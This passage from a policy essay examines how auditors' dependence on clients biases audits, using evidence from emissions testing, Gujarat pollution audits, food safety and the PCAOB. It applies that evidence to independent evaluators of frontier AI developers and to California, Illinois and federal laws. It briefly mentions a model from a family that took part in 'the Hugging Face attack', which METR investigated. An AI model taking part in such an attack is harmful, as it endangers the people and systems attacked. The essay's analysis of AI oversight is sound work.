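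A client that chooses its own auditor can bias the audit before it begins, even if no auditor changes a report out of fear. Suppose that ten auditors are qualified, two of them would overlook a serious problem, and the client knows which two. Random assignment gives the client a 20 percent chance of getting a lenient auditor, while free choice makes it almost certain. Free choice also rewards auditors for becoming known as lenient. A contract that the client cannot end or renew therefore doesn't solve the problem if the client picked the auditor.

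### When car owners choose their inspector

Many US states require emissions tests for cars and license private garages to do them. Drivers want to pass, and they can go to a different garage next time. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that Californian drivers could generally give inspectors an incentive to help them pass.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) estimates the size of the effect. State officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside. About 40 percent of vehicles would have failed by the officials' standard, but private inspectors' actions cut the failure rate to about 20 percent. Some of these actions were mild, such as warming up the engine before the test. But newer cars tested at dealerships failed as often as in the officials' tests. Their warranties covered the repairs,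 so a failure cost the owner little.

Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Regulators had kept garages' failure rates from being published, yet strict garages still attracted fewer customers. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue. A reputation for leniency can therefore spread even among thousands of unrelated customers.

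*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Only about 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional competitor turned slightly more than one in a hundred failures into a pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

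Several comparisons suggest that fear of losing customers caused the leniency. Some garages tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from 2001 or later, whose tests were harder to manipulate. For older cars, each competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

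The effect of each nearby competitor is small compared with the gap Hubbard found in California. This may be partly because most drivers can reach another garage by driving further, so even a garage without close neighbours can lose customers. The New York study shows that a fixed fee is not enough to prevent lenient testing when clients can choose who examines them. It does not show what would happen if someone else paid, because drivers still paid for their own tests.

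### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing all three powers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, because inspections by the state regulator seemed to be failing. The plants hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

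As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 at the regulator's listed prices, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

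Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that they found to be subject to this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

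1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

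Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced measurements at plants under the old system. Of the auditors' readings there, 29 percent falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

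The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit by about 80 percent, from 29 to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the others. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result, and neither can a general increase in the firms' income, which would have affected all their audits.

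About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because they released less water pollution. The effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants improved most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits how the regulator enforced the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator was known to act on the worst results. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

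### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the new system together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. In the deterrence condition, assignment lowers d, and repeat measurements raise p (the chance of exposure). Bonuses reward accuracy directly, so they can work even without the threat of dismissal. The higher fee added little to honest auditors' profit, and so to what they had to lose, because the extra measurements cost about as much as the fee increase.

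The timing is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but no similar jump occurred at the other plants. The repeat measurements also seem to have had an effect. During the final round, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

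No comparable evidence isolates random assignment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a pool pays but plants still choose, plants can look for a lenient auditor. If plants choose and someone checks the readings, auditors known for leniency can still win business. If an outside body assigns auditors but pays too little, the auditors may not do the work. If nobody checks them, a plant can pay for a favourable result. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment supports only the package as a whole.

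Gujarat nevertheless made random assignment of auditors permanent. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of policies against poverty, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator required it in guidelines issued in 2015. It is less certain that the improvement will last, because the experiment covered only two years and the people who check the auditors could eventually collude with them.

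### Applying this to AI developers

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, hundreds of plants and standard procedures for measuring pollution, whereas frontier AI has six developers, going by the White House accord, and a handful of evaluators. Much of the evaluators' work requires judgment, so two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Some tests could still be repeated, as the pollution measurements were, if developers kept copies of the models and let a second evaluator rerun a random sample.

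The table compares the main proposals for changing who selects and pays evaluators.

| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays | Can the developer replace the evaluator? | Knowledge of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees that only replace payment | Developer | Industry fund | Yes | Kept |
| Pooled fees with selection by the fund | Fund | Industry fund | Not directly | Lost at each change |
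| Philanthropic funding | Evaluator and developer agree | Donors | Yes, by ending access | Kept while access lasts |
| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Levy or public money | No | Lost when the assignment ends |
| Direct public auditing | Government | Levy or public money | No | Kept if staff stay |
| Appointment by a board committee | Committee | Developer | Only through the committee | Kept |

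### Pooled industry fees

CNBC reported that Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding in the long term, but this preference concerns only who pays evaluators. If developers still picked their evaluators, a pool that paid the fees would stop a developer from withholding them, but the developer could still replace an evaluator that displeased it.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) goes further, proposing a fund that would both select and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated contribution of roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. If six companies contributed, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million a year, far more than METR would have annually if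 it spread its recent donations over five years.

This would largely remove an evaluator's dependence on any one developer for fees and appointments. But a voluntary fund with six contributors may choose lenient assessors to keep those contributors, just as an evaluator with six clients may be lenient to keep its clients. Companies would have less influence over the fund if they committed money for several years or if the law required them to contribute. The developers could also agree among themselves that they preferred lenient assessments, and no contribution formula would prevent that.

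The developer would still control access. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have adequate access and a protected way to report interference, and they want penalties for companies that retaliate. Without such rules, a fund could send a strict evaluator to a developer, and the developer could refuse the evaluator's requests for records.

They also want to rotate assessors after a set period. Rotation makes less sense once the fund selects and pays assessors, because the developer can no longer threaten their income. It would still limit friendships with the developer's staff and hopes of a job there, but each change would lose the outgoing assessor's knowledge of the developer's systems.

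### Philanthropic funding

Donations remove a developer's control over an evaluator's budget, and they let the evaluator keep its knowledge of the developer for as long as it keeps access. But the developer still controls that access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR might have there. Donations also leave social ties and shared workplaces in place. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

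Evaluators can also depend on donors. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter asking frontier developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replies that many of the forum's members grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and whose donors have funded much work on AI risk. He also points to people who have worked at several of these organisations or at AI companies. For instance, one member's chief executive had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to the movement.

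These ties do not show that any evaluator changed a finding. If they cause a bias, it may be the opposite of the one developers cause, since donors who fear AI may prefer reports that find danger. An evaluator that depends on such donors might exaggerate a problem but would have less reason to hide one. If so, its reassuring reports deserve more trust than its alarming ones. Shared donors also reduce the value of having several evaluators, because twelve organisations that rely on the same few donors may share the same bias.

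### Assignment by a public body

A public body that assigned evaluators to developers and could stop developers from dismissing them would come closest to the Gujarat system. A levy on developers could cover the cost. Licensing alone would still let developers choose among the licensed evaluators.

Assignment would also help if developers' secrecy rules limited an evaluator to one client at a time, which is where deterrence is weakest. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that developers and evaluators had discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If a public body assigned the evaluator, the evaluator's future work at every developer would depend on that body's view of its record, so it could lose much more than one client by concealing what it found.

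Random assignment may be impossible where only one evaluator has the right skills, for example in testing biological risks. Assigning that evaluator would still help, because most of the benefit comes from removing the developer's power to dismiss the evaluator.

The main drawback is lost knowledge. With the detection and reporting rates from the earlier rotation example, auditors report about 71 percent of serious problems if 5 percent of clients change auditors each year and learning takes one year. If every client changed auditors every year, auditors would report at most 70 percent, even if they never hid anything. Under four-year assignments, auditors who hid nothing would report 85 percent, or 75 percent if learning took three years.

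Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive. A long assignment does not give the client back its power over the auditor if the public body decides what happens when the assignment ends. An evaluator's knowledge of an AI developer's code may become outdated quickly, so frequent reassignment would waste less of it, but familiarity with the developer's staff and records lasts longer.

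### Direct public auditing

A government agency could employ the auditors. Developers then couldn't select, pay or dismiss them, and the agency could keep its knowledge of each developer for many years. California's roadside tests support this option, since officials with no customers to lose failed about twice as many cars as private inspectors did. But drivers faced no penalty for failing a roadside test, so they had no reason to pressure the officials.

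Public inspection may not be effective either, and Gujarat's High Court turned to private auditors because it had seemed ineffective there. A public agency also depends on politicians for its budget, and a government that wants domestic developers to succeed may prefer reassuring results. Frontier audits would need specialists whom developers can pay far more than an agency can, and Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of staff suggests that recruitment would be hard.

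Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor's power comes from the law, so the bank cannot end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Embedded evaluators at AI developers have no such protection. According to Reuters, Anthropic has also reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. If a public auditor needed such approval, developers could suppress its findings even if they did not control its pay or appointment.

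### Appointment by an independent board committee

A committee of directors who do not work for the developer could choose the evaluator, set its fee and decide whether to keep it. US listed companies already use audit committees in this way for their financial auditors. This reform is the easiest of these to introduce, and the evaluator could keep its knowledge of the developer because the developer would not be forced to change evaluators.

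The committee would remove managers' direct power over the evaluator only if it made decisions without them. In the Dutch audit tenders, managers took part. The evaluator would also depend on the committee, and the Australian findings on partners whose clients shared an audit committee member suggest that auditors try to please directors as well as managers.

Directors represent the company and its owners, so, like investors, they are less concerned about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders. A committee of directors is therefore better suited to protecting owners from managers than to protecting the public from the company.

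### Shares and future jobs

An evaluator's staff can have their own reasons to please a developer, no matter who pays their employer. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell. They may also hope to work for a company they have assessed.

The amounts could be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher owned $2 million of a developer's shares and an unfavourable report lowered their value by 1 percent. The researcher would lose $20,000. If the report also made the researcher ten percentage points less likely to get a job paying an extra $500,000 a year for four years, the expected loss from that would be $200,000, nearly as much as the $220,000 that the whole audit firm in the earlier example expects to lose by reporting a problem. However, a developer might instead want to hire someone who had found serious flaws.

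Rules can reduce both temptations by excluding shareholders from an assessment and making assessors wait before taking a job at the developer. But former employees already know the developer's systems, and an evaluator would otherwise have to pay to acquire that knowledge. Excluding everyone who still owns shares would remove some of the people who could find problems fastest, and a ban on later jobs would make specialists harder to recruit.

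## Accreditation and oversight of auditors

A rule against holding a client's shares achieves little unless somebody checks that auditors obey it. In many industries an accreditor does this. An accreditor is an outside body that recognises auditors who meet its requirements and can withdraw that recognition. Clients may still choose and pay their auditors, but they must choose from the accreditor's list. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a similar role with legal force, because only firms registered with it may audit US listed companies.

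### What an accreditor can change

An accreditor starts by screening applicants, and can turn away those who lack the skills or have close ties to the companies they would audit. Screening can raise the average chance that an auditor finds a problem, and it may keep out some dishonest firms. But screening does not change the incentives of the auditors who are accredited, which depend on what the accreditor does afterwards.

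An accreditor that re-examines finished audits raises p, the chance of exposure in the deterrence condition. If clients need a recognised auditor and the accreditor withdraws recognition from an auditor it catches, all of that auditor's other clients have to leave. This raises a, the share of income from other clients that the auditor loses, to 1. Fines and bans on individuals add to L, the other penalties. The table shows the effect on an auditor with five clients, each worth 1, using the earlier illustrative values with L set to 0.

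| What the accreditor does | p | a | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| Withdraws recognition after exposure | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only just |
| Inspects enough to double the chance of exposure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Does both | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |

The accreditor needs to inspect only a minority of audits. If its inspectors recognise a concealed problem half the time when they re-examine an audit, checking a random 22 percent of audits would double the chance of exposure from 10 to 20 percent. Inspections also reduce the need for harsh punishment. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the accreditor must withdraw recognition from every auditor that it or anyone else exposes, but at 15 percent it needs to do so in only one case out of six.

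Strict entry requirements also reduce the number of auditors, so those who remain can charge more and earn larger quasi-rents. Larger quasi-rents encourage reporting only if inspection or withdrawal already works. In the example, doubling every quasi-rent widens the margin in favour of reporting from 0.1 to 0.2 when p is 0.2, but widens the margin in favour of concealment from 0.2 to 0.4 when p is 0.1 and a is 0.5.

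For evaluators of AI developers, the threat of withdrawal is weaker because they have so few clients to lose.

| Equal clients | Chance of exposure needed if half the other clients leave | Chance needed if all of them leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 | 33 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 | 25 percent | 17 percent |
| 6 | 14 percent | 8 percent |

An evaluator with only one client would lose that client anyway if an audit failure were exposed, so the threat of losing accreditation deters it only if it expects to profit from future clients or would lose donors. Inspection matters more for such an evaluator.

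### Peanuts and breast implants

Food manufacturers often require their suppliers to pass audits, and the suppliers hire and pay the auditors. Timothy Lytton and Lesley McAllister examined the resulting conflict of interest in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014). In one well-known case, the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Georgia received a "superior" rating in 2008, months before the salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill.

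The New York Times reported in 2009 that the auditor, who worked for AIB International, had less than a day to inspect a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. The peanut company knew he was coming and paid for the visit. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, which he was not required to test for. Kellogg, which had relied on the audit's rating, lost about $70 million in the recall. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the peanut company's plants in earlier years and refused to buy from the company.

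These facts suggest that the auditor missed the problem, and they don't show that the auditor hid it. The risk of losing its many other clients did not give AIB International's auditor more time or more knowledge of peanuts. Better screening of auditors could have supplied that expertise, and a surprise repeat visit might have shown that the rating was undeserved. Government inspection did not guarantee detection either, since Georgia's inspectors had visited the plant and recorded only minor violations.

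The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows what can go wrong even when a government authorises the auditor. PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. EU law required it to get approval from a notified body, a private firm that a member state has authorised to certify medical devices. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. The EU Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

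The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless evidence suggested that a device was unsafe. An auditor could therefore do what its authorisation required and still be unlikely to catch a client that hid things before each visit. In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years.

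The penalty was slow and incomplete. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss eleven years away has a present value of about a third of its full amount. TÜV Rheinland continued to certify medical devices, and in 2019 it gained authorisation under stricter EU rules.

### Inspections by the US audit regulator

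The PCAOB, which Congress created after Arthur Andersen's collapse, re-examines a selection of past audits. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer.

The prospect of inspection seems to have driven out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). These auditors had worse records than those that stayed, or had avoided review. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report from the next auditor. Clients with a new auditor may differ from other companies, but the result is what one would expect if inspections screened out weak auditors.

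Inspections may also have changed the behaviour of auditors that stayed. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were subject to inspection with others whose auditors were not. Auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern reports and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed less sign of manipulating profits. This is better evidence about p than a comparison before and after 2002, because much else changed at that time, although countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways.

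Researchers disagree about whether clients pay attention. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that US companies did not seem to use PCAOB reports to judge audit quality. One possible reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects them within a year. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that non-US auditors gained 4 to 6 percent in market share over their rivals after an inspection. Clients can therefore value recognition, as they must if losing it is to hurt an auditor. But a system that hides the worst findings keeps *a* low even when it raises *p*.

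An auditor that knows which audits the inspectors will examine can be careful with only those. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections with the help of people who had worked at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and went back over some of the listed audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Random selection works only if the selected audits stay secret, so rules on staff moving from the regulator to auditors matter as much as rules on moves between auditors and clients.

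### Why an accreditor may hold back

An accreditor funded by auditors' fees has the same problem as an auditor funded by clients' fees. If it has five registered auditors that pay equally, removing one costs it a fifth of its fee income. If several accreditors compete, an auditor can also threaten to move to a more lenient one. Funding the accreditor from another source avoids much of this. The PCAOB's budget, for example, comes mainly from a levy on listed companies, not from the audit firms it inspects. Having a single public accreditor also prevents auditors from switching, though the accreditor still depends on politicians.

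Regulators may hesitate to bar an auditor that clients cannot easily replace. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm whose deficient work had affected more than 1,500 company filings, and its clients had to find other auditors. Germany's audit regulator was more lenient with EY, one of the world's four largest audit firms, which had audited the German payments company Wirecard before it collapsed in a fraud. In 2023 the regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed clients for two years. EY could keep its existing clients, so the sanction barely reduced R, its quasi-rents from other clients.

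Milder penalties that a regulator will actually use may deter auditors better than a ban it will never impose. The regulator can bar the partner who signed the report, take away one type of work or order an outside review of the firm's other audits. In the earlier example of a partner who keeps 20 percent of the income from his or her own client, a fairly small personal penalty could change the partner's decision. In AI, an accreditor that bars an evaluator could also let its staff, except those responsible, move to another organisation so that their knowledge of the developer isn't lost.

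A further objection is that accreditation replaces judgement with checklists. In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. Shortly before, an auditor had given the farm's packing plant 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. He had noted on the first page of his report that the farm did not use a disinfectant in its wash water, but this barely lowered the score. Inspectors like checklists because it is easy to verify that an auditor completed every item. But fixed procedures also made the repeat measurements in Gujarat possible, and without a common method an accreditor cannot tell whether two auditors honestly disagree or one is concealing a problem. AI evaluators could repeat each other's tests exactly and explain their judgements in writing, which the accreditor would review separately.

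Strict entry requirements may also leave too few auditors. When the EU replaced its medical device rules after the PIP affair, notified bodies had to apply again for authorisation. Too few were ready, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 and 2028. The exits that DeFond and Lennox studied were less worrying because the weakest firms left and others could take their clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, so it resembles the European case more closely. An accreditor could recognise an evaluator for one subject, such as biological risks, without requiring competence in all of them.

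### California recognises auditors but does not require audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant has technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and does not depend on the company it assesses for its operations or management. A designated organisation may accept payment from that company at market rates, but not if the payment depends on the result.

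The agency must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Each year, a designated organisation must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The law does not require it to submit its audits for re-examination, so a false report could easily go unnoticed.

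The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation or have an audit at all. An organisation that lost its designation could still work for any developer that did not mind, so a would rise only if customers, insurers or courts cared about the designation. The law gives developers one modest incentive to be audited, because an audit that followed the recognised standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

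An earlier version of the law would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish two levels of standards for auditors, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law leaves the criteria to an existing agency and requires it to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology, but their employers are the auditors' future clients and may prefer criteria that lenient auditors can meet.

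The independence criteria will also need interpretation. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The credits equal about 3 percent of the contributions METR received in 2024, so METR could probably have paid for them. It is harder for an auditor to avoid needing the company's own model to read the evidence, and the agency will have to decide whether that counts as operational dependence.

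The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An embedded evaluator who looks for misbehaviour in a training run might therefore fall outside this definition.

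Registration asks little of an auditor. It submits its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and an account of its methods. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which limits the agency's financial interest in keeping bad auditors registered. Once registered, an auditor must follow stricter rules:

- It may not have a financial or other relationship with the client that would be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count.
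- It may not audit systems or controls that it designed or ran for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who had an important role in the audited matter as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets auditors start looking for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, which does little to reduce the temptation of future employment. Licensed accountants can meet the independence requirements by following their own profession's standards.

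The agency may investigate reported violations, but it does not have to inspect auditors routinely. Outsiders seldom see how an auditor reached its conclusions, so the best source of complaints may be the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Removal would be a serious penalty because it ends the auditor's right to do covered audits in the state.

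The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called a register premature without objective standards and warned that it would "breed distrust". That could happen if customers mistake a registration number for proof of quality, although the agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement. Even before standards exist, though, a register can help injured parties and regulators find out who did the work.

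### Illinois requires audits but does not recognise auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

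The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience of working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. The fee rule prevents a bonus for a clean report but not dismissal after a bad one, so it does not change d (the added chance of dismissal) or q (the quasi-rent at stake).

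According to a column in The Korea Times (2026), Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline them, and the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". A developer could hire an auditor that another developer had dropped for poor work, as long as the auditor could show some competence.

The law does give outsiders better evidence. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The report must describe important departures from the law's requirements, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, which makes it easier for other clients to hold that person responsible, even if they later change firms. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within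 30 days of receiving the report.

Developers pay the penalties for violations. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million, rising to $3 million. These fines are small for companies of this size, and they do not increase L, the auditor's own penalties.

The two states' laws could support each other if Illinois developers or their customers insisted on California-designated auditors. An auditor would then have something to lose from misconduct in either state. The timing is awkward, because the first mandatory audits in Illinois can begin on the day California's criteria are due, and California's register may open a year later. Companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire external auditors earlier, by the end of 2026.

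### The proposed federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would combine compulsory assessments with a licence. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees, with no further action recorded. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

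Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough. A separate auditor would check whether each large developer followed its own framework, according to a Policy Gradients post that supports the bill and describes both checks. The bill defines a very large developer as one with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past three years. It requires the compliance auditor to be competent and have no financial interest, in nearly the same words as Illinois.

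An Under Secretary of Commerce could license a verification organisation only after finding it independent of the whole AI industry, not just of the developer it assesses. Accenture's Faculty, for example, might have difficulty qualifying because Accenture promotes the use of Anthropic's tools. The regulations would also require verification organisations to disclose their sources of funding.

The bill's rules on losing a licence are its most interesting part for deterrence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete, or it lost its independence. The licence would also be at risk if models the organisation had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of protection against catastrophic risk. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections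 that the developer had not carried out.

This gives an evaluator a direct reason to report a serious weakness. If it conceals one that later comes to light, it loses its licence and every client that needs a licensed verifier. If it reports the weakness, it can cite the report in its defence. The developer could still switch verifiers afterwards, but it would have less reason to if the next one faced the same rule.

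But under this rule, an honest verifier could lose its licence for missing a problem that nobody could reasonably have found. To protect itself, it might list every imaginable weakness and recommend correcting them all, just as auditors who fear lawsuits may issue warnings about healthy companies. Readers would then struggle to pick out the serious findings. Under a better version of the rule, a verifier would lose its licence only if its work had been unreasonable. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a verifier that had hidden a problem could claim to have missed it.

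A June draft of the legislation also shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This protection could attract evaluators that cannot afford a lawsuit over a catastrophe, but it would lower L, so deterrence would depend mostly on the threat of losing the licence. If only two or three organisations held licences, it is uncertain whether the Department of Commerce would revoke one.

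Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for results. But competition made New York's vehicle inspectors more lenient, and it may have done the same to credit rating agencies. Competing verifiers would have reason to be strict only if losing a licence hurt them more than losing a client, and if the government checked their work often enough that lenient verifiers were likely to lose their licences.

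### Voluntary standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. No accreditor enforces it, so an evaluator that ignores it doesn't lose a licence, but readers can judge evaluations against it. SecureBio could cite the standard when it disclosed how little time OpenAI had given it. That disclosure gives readers a reason to trust a clean result less, but it depends on the evaluator's willingness to admit that its own work fell short.

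The standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues want would work by lowering d, because a developer would gain less by replacing one evaluator with another if they all asked for the same access and the same right to publish. With the illustrative values, halving d from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the chance of exposure needed to deter an evaluator with three clients from 25 to 12.5 percent. But an evaluator short of clients could win work by accepting less, so an accreditor would have to refuse to recognise any evaluator that did.

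| Scheme | Who recognises auditors | Main independence rules | Who checks their work | What an auditor can lose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | State agency | No operational dependence on the client; fee may not depend on the result | Agency reviews applications and yearly reports on methods | Voluntary designation | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | Same agency, by registration | No relationship that impairs independence; no auditing of own work; no job talks during the audit | Agency, after a complaint | Right to carry out covered audits | Law; register due by January 2029 |
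| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nobody | No financial interest on either side; fee may not depend on the result | No dedicated body | No licence to lose | Law; audits begin in January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Department of Commerce | Independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding | Department of Commerce | Licence to verify very large developers | Bill in committee |
| AEF-1 | Nobody | Voluntary minimum conditions | Readers, from what evaluators disclose | Reputation | In use |
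| Brundage and colleagues | No body in place | Standard terms against auditor shopping | No body in place | Nothing yet | Proposal |
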